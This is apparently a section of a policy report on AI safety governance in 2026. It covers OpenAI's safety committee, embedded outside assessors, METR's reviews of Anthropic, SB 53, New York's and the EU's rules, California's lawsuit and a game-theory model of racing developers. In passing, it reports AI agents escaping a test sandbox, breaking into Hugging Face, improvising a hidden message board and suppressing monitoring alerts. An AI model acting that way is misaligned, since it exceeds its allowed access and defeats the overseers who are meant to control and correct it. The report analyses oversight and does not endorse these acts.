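Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026. He helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback while at OpenAI, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

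His appointment met the requirement for a second Foundation director who is not on the company's board, about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page that grades OpenAI's compliance. On the SSC, Kolter and Christiano therefore owe a duty only to the nonprofit, while D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman owe duties to both the nonprofit and the company. Not For Private Gain points out that D'Angelo also runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer, so halting a release could keep a new model from his own firm. He may still judge a release on its merits, and he has shown more willingness than most to confront management, as one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman in 2023.

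A shortage of time and staff may limit the committee more than divided loyalty does. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time for the nonprofit on overseeing the company. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. They work for the company, so the committee learns about a model largely from people whose employer wants to release it. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, but his description doesn't fit well with the nonprofit's role, since it is supposed to have the final say.

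### Whether the committee has stopped anything

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", and that it had more often held up other models by asking for further information before its final review. He said management had not pushed back.

Kolter's court testimony is the best evidence so far that people outside OpenAI's management have changed a release date. It is still limited, because nobody has disclosed which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or whether the committee was applying the Preparedness Framework. The lack of resistance could mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that the delays it asked for caused them little trouble. The informal delays may matter more, since a manager who expects awkward questions has a reason to finish the tests first.

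Kolter testified three months before OpenAI assessed Astra, so none of this covers that model. The SSC has the final say on releasing models such as Astra, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story. But OpenAI said its leadership decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, on the advice of its internal Safety Advisory Group. If the SSC reviewed that decision, neither the committee nor the company appears to have said so. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September also appears to have come from OpenAI's own staff. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent without enough restraint on unauthorised behaviour. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026)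 attributed the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers.

The SSC may not have known about the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board since May. In late June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test that later got out of hand, but advised that stopping it was not required. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the SSC, which OpenAI later put in charge of overseeing the investigation. Even full authority to halt releases would not have helped in June, because no release was under way, and the SSC could not have objected to the test if nobody had told it about the test.

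### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has no direct counterpart to the SSC. In 2023 it designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. The trustees could therefore respond to a reckless release by installing directors who would replace the chief executive. This kind of power, which OpenAI's board used in 2023, is slow and drastic. Anthropic also allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

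The trustees' powers under the Responsible Scaling Policy are more practical. They must approve any decision that rests largely on the comparison with rivals, which amounts to a veto. This veto applies only if management concedes that the comparison played a major part.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside testers have usually worked on a company's terms. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it got a version without safeguards and could read the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several developers, and each approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

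In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and on 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would do so too. On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ a good deal:

| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
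| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers, and publishes some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that existing monitors missed | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, of the monitors, is planned |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller study intended for 2027 |

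Apollo and METR have good subjects to investigate. Apollo will examine training records as well as finished models, so it may find out whether training rewarded the behaviour OpenAI fears. METR can study failures that never appear in a system card.

#### What they may see

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will work on site and see selected tests, many transcripts and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce says this is not comparable to "employee-level" access. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should at least discourage unreasonable refusals.

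If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at the company and can then appeal to executives and the SSC, which has the power to halt a release. Transluce can also take a concern directly to the SSC.

Apollo Research cannot publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the company's right to explain publicly the limits on its work, and Apollo may need to use that right in such cases. The attestation rule protects OpenAI from a single employee's mistake or grudge, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate remark out of the report. Employees may be cautious anyway after the dismissal of the three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's technical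 contact at OpenAI.

#### Independence and publication

OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are necessary because the field is so small. For example, Mikita Balesni, one of the fired researchers, was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder now sits on the SSC.

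Goodfire's position is the most awkward. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money is decent evidence of independence. But Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and the work's stated audience supports his view.

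Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and may ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo has agreed that OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Both assessors may explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

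The restriction on internal models is the more damaging of the two. A framework is supposed to work before a release, and in July the danger came partly from a model that no customer could use. If Transluce found something alarming in such a model, the SSC would read about it in the full report, but the public version would omit it.

The terms that Apollo and Transluce have described give them no power to stop a release or a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such programmes may not amount to much if the findings "carry little weight in actual decisions". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers consider the pilot far short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees that the promise was broken, but he is pleased with the choice of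 assessors and notes that no one was forcing OpenAI to admit them. Both reactions seem right, because the pilot is a real improvement on an approved blog post but does not give the assessors employee-level access.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has been checking Anthropic's claims for longer, and its results give some idea of what the new assessors might achieve. In March 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic had shared an unredacted copy of the report, and METR could comment on the redactions. METR found the evidence generally clear.

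METR's next review, in May, was much more critical. METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep the underlying evidence private.

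On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. These tasks are the easiest to measure, so the estimate does not mean that all of Anthropic's research had doubled in speed. METR also found that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration.

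Outside checks are meant to catch problems like that second finding. Anthropic's policy relies heavily on Risk Reports, and readers of the August report could not tell from it that the company was moving faster than the report suggested. METR had criticised Anthropic's treatment of the same subject in May, so public criticism evidently hadn't fixed the problem by August. Criticism may have had more effect in November, when Anthropic declared its research threshold met five days after METR published. But Anthropic had already warned investors that this might be imminent, so METR may only have confirmed what the company was about to say.

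Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That is a good reason, since a safety review that helped rivals automate research would defeat its purpose. METR is more credible than Anthropic on this question because it has no model to sell, but readers still have to trust its estimate, since independent researchers cannot redo the calculation.

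### Who can see, publish and stop

| Body | See | Publish | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSC | Briefings, reports on request and Transluce's full findings | Rarely does | Releases, yes; training, unclear |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can demand an outside review | No regular public reports on releases | Through the board, or by veto when the case rests on rivals |
| Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI | What OpenAI grants | Yes, subject to redactions | No |
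| METR at OpenAI | Records and checkpoints from the largest run | Earlier work needed OpenAI's approval | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings | Some findings | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data and some unredacted reports | Conclusions, without much of the evidence | No |

No body has all three powers. Giving assessors a veto would be one answer, but a company would then look for the most lenient assessor it could find, and a team of six on a short visit can be wrong about a product worth billions. An assessor who could block a launch would also face the pressure that now falls on management, perhaps with fewer people to resist it.

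It seems better to leave the decision with the SSC and ensure that the assessors' findings reach it in time. Transluce already has the right to take a concern straight to the committee. OpenAI could add a rule that no model launches until the committee has answered an assessor's serious objection in writing. The assessor could then publish that it had objected, even if the details stayed secret. The rule would burden OpenAI only when an assessor seriously objected, and the committee would then have to make a decision that somebody outside the company knew about.

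The committee would need its own staff to judge such objections, and its powers would have to last. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights will remain in force after the stock market listing. Once OpenAI is listed, halting a release would affect its share price the same day.

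## Laws that make a company follow its own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The state can fine a company that breaks its framework. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can hold back a release but cannot fine the company. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union's AI Act imposes duties that apply regardless of what a company has promised.

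### What SB 53 requires

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, presented the bill as a way to make existing practice mandatory. According to a California State Senate press release, it "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field".

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's public collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used for any later fine-tuning. The law places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer whose model achieved the same abilities with less computing power would not be covered. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to change these definitions.

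A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The law doesn't specify how low the thresholds or how good the safeguards must be, so a company could comply by writing and following an undemanding framework.

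The rules on publication are stricter. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use. Google's three-week delay with the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card and xAI's six-week delay with Grok 4's would probably be violations today. Calling a model "experimental" would excuse a delay only if the company had shared the model mainly for development or evaluation.

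SB 53 does little to stop a company from changing its framework. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to give notice beforehand. Anthropic amended its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. SB 53 would have allowed this, provided that Anthropic explained the change.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages it, and about whether a large developer complies with its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A large developer must also send summaries of its assessments of the risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

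#### Whistleblowers

The law forbids retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

But SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed this group. The employee must also report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. The list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so SB 53 would probably not have protected Tomek Korbak's communications with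 METR, whatever OpenAI's real reason for firing him. An older California law, which SB 53 leaves in place, covers employees more generally.

#### Incidents that a developer must report

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

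- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

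The July break-in at Hugging Face physically hurt nobody and caused far less than the billion dollars of damage that the law treats as catastrophic. Only the fourth category might have applied, because on a strict reading the agents subverted controls by escaping and improvising a message board. But California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

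In August OpenAI asked the state to close this gap. It wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports. OpenAI had not supported the bill until the governor signed it, and it made this request in the last days of the legislative session, with little time left to act. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had often criticised OpenAI over the bill, welcomed the proposal because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

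### New York and the European Union

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law, SB 53. The amended act is somewhat stricter than SB 53 on incident reports and repeat violations, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

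The EU's AI Act instead requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. A company that doesn't sign it must show the European Commission that it complies by other means. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed.

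Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must write a framework and give the Commission a copy. They also commit to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This commitment is the closest these laws come to requiring a company to halt. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Commission can find them inadequate, whereas SB 53 gives California no comparable power.

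| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risk |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
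| Enforcer | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn, while the penalty clause in SB 53 provides only for fines.

#### The fines beside a month of revenue

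OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, or about $4.5 million an hour. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which OpenAI takes in about every 13 minutes. California would have to prove more than 3,000 violations, each fined at the maximum, for the penalties to equal one month's revenue of about $3.3 billion. When the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI might face millions of dollars in fines, which would require several violations.

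At the third quarter's rate, OpenAI would take in $40 billion a year, so the maximum EU fine would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. The maximum for a fine decided in 2027 would probably be a little lower, because the Commission would use 2026 turnover and OpenAI earned less in the earlier quarters.

The generous estimate for holding back Astra for four weeks was about $1 billion in lost sales. That could be a thousand times California's fine, so a company that cared only about the fine would break its framework and pay. The EU maximum is large enough to change that decision, if the company expects the Commission to catch it and to impose something near the maximum. A company would also have to consider legal costs, bad publicity and its relations with officials, so even California's fine isn't negligible, but it is still far too small to make a costly delay the cheaper choice.

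### OpenAI's separate document for regulators

In May 2026, OpenAI designated its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. The document is also the public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps under the EU Code. In announcing it, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI thus keeps its legally required framework separate from its voluntary one. Anthropic had made the same division in December 2025, with a Frontier Compliance Framework for California alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

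The two OpenAI documents use different definitions of a disaster, and neither quite matches the law:

| Source | What counts as severe or catastrophic |
|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
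| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of certain kinds |
| EU AI Act | Large-scale effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, with no number |

A chemical release that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would count as catastrophic under SB 53 if a model had given expert-level help with the weapon. The Frontier Governance Framework mentions only deaths, though the word "including" leaves OpenAI room to count the injuries too. The release would not count under the Preparedness Framework.

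The Frontier Governance Framework's lower threshold for harm adds much less caution than it suggests, because OpenAI kept nearly the same capability thresholds. In cybersecurity, Tier 2 resembles the Preparedness Framework's High threshold, and Tier 3 uses almost the same wording as Critical. A model therefore has to be about as capable as before to trigger anything, even though a smaller disaster now counts. OpenAI did add harmful manipulation, which covers some of the dangers it dropped when it removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. But it set no tiers for manipulation and expects to deal with it mostly by monitoring models after release.

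The largest difference is that the Frontier Governance Framework has no rule for Tier 3, its top threshold, like the Preparedness Framework's halt at Critical. If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". This implies some limit on development when the risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI doesn't state one.

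| Promise | Can someone enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Halt development at Critical (Preparedness Framework) | Probably not directly under SB 53 |
| Don't deploy a model with unacceptable risk (Frontier Governance Framework) | Yes, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable |
| Publish risk summaries with each new frontier model | Yes, SB 53 requires it |
| Explain material changes to the legal framework within 30 days | Yes, SB 53 requires it |
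| Let the Safety and Security Committee halt a release | Yes, by the two attorneys general who approved the 2025 restructuring |
| Give outside evaluators the same access as employees | Not under SB 53 |

OpenAI's firmest promise is therefore among those least protected by law. California could try to apply SB 53 to it, because the law defines a framework broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description. The Frontier Governance Framework also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions. OpenAI would answer that the law requires only one framework and that it has clearly identified which document that is.

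The ban on misleading statements gives the voluntary document some legal weight, even though OpenAI may be free to abandon the halt rule. The company can't claim to have halted work on a model while secretly continuing. Publicly promising to follow the rule without intending to could also be a misleading statement about how it manages risk. The state would have to overcome the good-faith exception, which is hard when the wording permits several honest readings.

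### What California's lawsuit pleads

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face incident. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but mainly to argue that it deceived the public. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, when it actually ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape for weeks, and did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack. A court could accept all this without deciding what any clause of the Preparedness Framework means.

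SB 53 could still matter in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another statute as the unlawful practice. One item in the Frontier Governance Framework's list of security measures seems relevant. OpenAI wrote that model execution is "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation with limited outgoing connections. OpenAI could reply that this was true and that the models broke through the sandbox. The courts would have to decide whether a weak sandbox satisfies a promise to have one, since SB 53 leaves such questions to them.

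The older laws also offer Bonta remedies that SB 53 lacks. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and he wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If each of the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators counted as one violation, the penalties would total only about $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted each deceptive message as a violation, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million on that basis against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of surgical mesh. A general consumer law could therefore cost OpenAI far more than SB 53.

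An injunction ordering OpenAI to change its practices might matter more than any money it had to pay, because OpenAI can amend its framework by itself but would need a court's permission to relax the injunction.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the company's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. These disclosures may help OpenAI show good faith, but Bonta also uses them in his case, citing OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. He also says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, and that it had publicly disclosed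 only 27 of the 80 incidents.

The Attorney General said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. But the first big case about an AI company's safety promises has so far relied on laws that would also apply to companies that have nothing to do with AI.

### The Commission and the research exemption

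The European Commission's AI Office began by asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this a first test of enforcement. The office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The questions covered the Hugging Face break-in and a similar case in which an Anthropic model got into three organisations' systems during testing.

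On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisation.

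The companies' best defence is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the provider puts it on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The exemption is there for a good reason, because without it a laboratory might need to satisfy a regulator before finding out what its model can do.

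But one of the two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, so an exemption for work done before a model reaches the market is hard to apply to it, although OpenAI could argue that the version without safeguards was a separate research model. The people who spoke to Bloomberg also argued that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code gives this argument some support, because its signatories agree to manage risk throughout a model's life. The Act also excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption. The drafters were thinking of deliberate trials, and it's unclear whether they would have counted a laboratory test that ended up in another company's servers.

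The Commission seems to have a reasonable case over GPT-5.6 Sol and a weaker one over the unreleased model. If the companies win on the unreleased model, European law would hardly apply to the period before release, when July's accident happened and when OpenAI's own halt rule is supposed to work. The Commission could still fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers to its questions.

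### Whether enforcement makes frameworks vaguer

A lawyer reviewing a framework that the state can enforce will want fewer promises in it. A company can violate "We will stop training at this score" much more easily than "We take appropriate measures." SB 53 strengthens the incentive to promise little because it punishes a company for missing its own standard but sets no minimum for that standard. Tyler Johnston could make his complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had written a fairly specific rule about misalignment safeguards.

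This worry applies to OpenAI's legal framework, under which the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" and adds safeguards "as appropriate". OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to that framework, while the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework.

Some evidence points the other way. The law requires an entry on each of ten subjects, so no large developer can leave out internal use or the security of its weights. Several companies have also published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, and OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework without weakening it to match the legal one. If companies keep a detailed voluntary policy beside a cautious legal one, readers lose little information, but they can no longer expect a regulator to enforce the detailed policy.

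Much of the effect of these laws depends on how strictly officials read general wording in a company's framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI policy well beyond the state. California could, for example, decide that a framework that merely repeats the statute's headings fails to describe an approach. It could also be more lenient with a company that missed an ambitious target and reported the failure promptly. Wording matters less in the EU because the duty to reduce risk there doesn't depend on what the company wrote, but a regulator then has to judge technical questions that it may not understand as well as the company does.

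### What a listed company tells its investors

OpenAI and Anthropic are planning public offerings. Under US securities law, investors who buy in such an offering can sue if the registration statement contains a materially false statement or is misleading because it leaves out a fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the usual legal protection for forecasts doesn't apply to initial public offerings.

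Vague assurances carry less legal risk. Hewlett-Packard shareholders sued after the chief executive broke the company's published code of ethics, and in 2017 a federal appeals court covering California rejected their suit. The judges found the code "inherently aspirational" and held that publishing it was not a promise that everyone would obey it. OpenAI might make a similar argument about a sentence such as "we build for safety at every step".

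Shareholders have been able to sue over specific safety claims. Massey Energy had told investors that it put safety first and had published favourable accident rates before an explosion at one of its coal mines killed 29 people in 2010. A court allowed the shareholders' suit to proceed, and the company's new owner later settled it for $265 million. An AI company would be making a similarly specific claim if it told investors that it had tested every model for a given danger, or that it monitored all its agents.

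Damages in an investor suit can be much larger than any penalty in SB 53, because they depend on how far the shares fall. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% fall would reduce the company's value by more than $60 billion, though investors could recover only losses tied to the misstatement on the shares covered by the suit. The risk of such a suit gives directors a financial reason to check that safety claims are true, and it may already have influenced Anthropic's disclosure about its threshold for automated research.

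Investors have different interests from the public, however. Securities law would let a company weaken its framework if it disclosed the change, or take a terrible risk if the prospectus described the risk well. Shareholders might even sue over a safety delay that the company had not warned them about.

### Federal proposals to override state law

Congress could override much of this. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which failed that July, according to California Attorney General Bonta, who had opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stayed in force.

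At least in public, the companies have changed their position on regulation. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, wrote in August 2026 that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been pushing less than a year earlier to overturn most state AI laws. OpenAI now favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that eventually become a national standard. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told the Guardian that he wants mandatory federal safety standards with a mechanism for a pause, and that he expects a law in early 2027.

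A single federal law could improve matters if it set a minimum standard for frameworks and covered models still in training. But it could also replace SB 53 with something weaker, since a company can ask for a national standard to avoid a strict state one. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it already lets California accept a federal incident-reporting system that is equivalent or stricter.

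Bonta's lawsuit might survive a federal ban on state AI laws that would end SB 53. The proposed ban that failed in 2025 made an exception for state laws that apply to businesses generally, such as those on unfair competition and public nuisance. If Congress passed a ban with the same exception, California could no longer fine OpenAI for breaking its framework, but it could still sue the company for misleading people about the framework.

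## Whether rival companies can bind one another

OpenAI and Anthropic both cite their rivals as a reason for not promising more, OpenAI in its adjustment clause and Anthropic when it gave up its general promise to pause. The argument has some force. A company that pauses alone loses customers, researchers and eventually the money for its safety work, and the public may face much the same danger from a less careful rival.

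### A game with two developers

The game below is an illustration with invented numbers. Two developers, A and B, are each about to start a training run that might produce a dangerous model. Each decides whether to pause or proceed, without knowing what the other will do. Each developer's pay-off combines its profits with its share of the harm from any accident.

| | B pauses | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
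| **A pauses** | 5 each | A gets 1.5, B gets 5.5 |
| **A proceeds** | A gets 5.5, B gets 1.5 | 2 each |

A gains 0.5 by proceeding, whatever B does. It gets 5.5 instead of 5 if B pauses, and 2 instead of 1.5 if B proceeds. B is in the same position, so both proceed and get 2, although each would get 5 if both paused. A company that pauses alone gets 1.5, the lowest payoff, because it loses the market and is still exposed to an accident at its rival.

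A penalty for proceeding changes the result if it is larger than 0.5, the gain from cheating. With a penalty of 0.6, A gets 4.9 by proceeding against a rival that pauses, less than the 5 it gets by pausing. Against a rival that proceeds, A gets 1.4 by proceeding and 1.5 by pausing, so pausing is now better in both cases. In practice, the gain from cheating may be far larger than a fine such as SB 53's. The penalty also has to be likely. If inspectors catch only one cheat in ten, the penalty must be more than 5.

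A reward for pausing would work just as well. Amodei relies on this in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but points out that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes others to race too. In the game's terms, Anthropic may be raising the rewards for both good practice and proceeding.

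If there is no penalty but a developer that proceeds alone bears more of the cost of an accident, perhaps because courts hold it liable, its pay-off from proceeding alone falls from 5.5 to 4.5. A now does better by pausing if B pauses, but still does better by proceeding if B proceeds, so both pausing and both proceeding are stable outcomes. If A thinks B is equally likely to do either, it expects 3.25 from each choice, so it should pause only if it thinks B will probably pause. If each can verify that the other has paused, neither has a reason to restart.

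Amodei wants AI legislation to leave existing liability law intact, and Mowshowitz agrees, but both think liability isn't enough. One limitation is that a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth, and the worst disasters described in the safety frameworks could cost more than that.

The model includes only two developers, but there are others, some of them in China, and if two companies pause together, a third may catch up. It also leaves out the public, so the pay-offs ignore most of the harm an accident would do. Nor does it account for developers' disagreements about the pay-offs. A company that trusts its own safeguards would expect to lose less from accidents if it proceeded.

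The game is also played only once. Suppose the developers face the original choice again with every new model, and that a single act of cheating ends cooperation for good. A developer that cheats then gains 0.5 once and loses 3 in every later round. Cooperating would be the better choice for any developer that values each round at least one-seventh as much as the one before. This result assumes that cheating is detected quickly and that no single round decides the race. A developer that expects AI to start improving itself may doubt the second assumption.

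### OpenAI's shared limits

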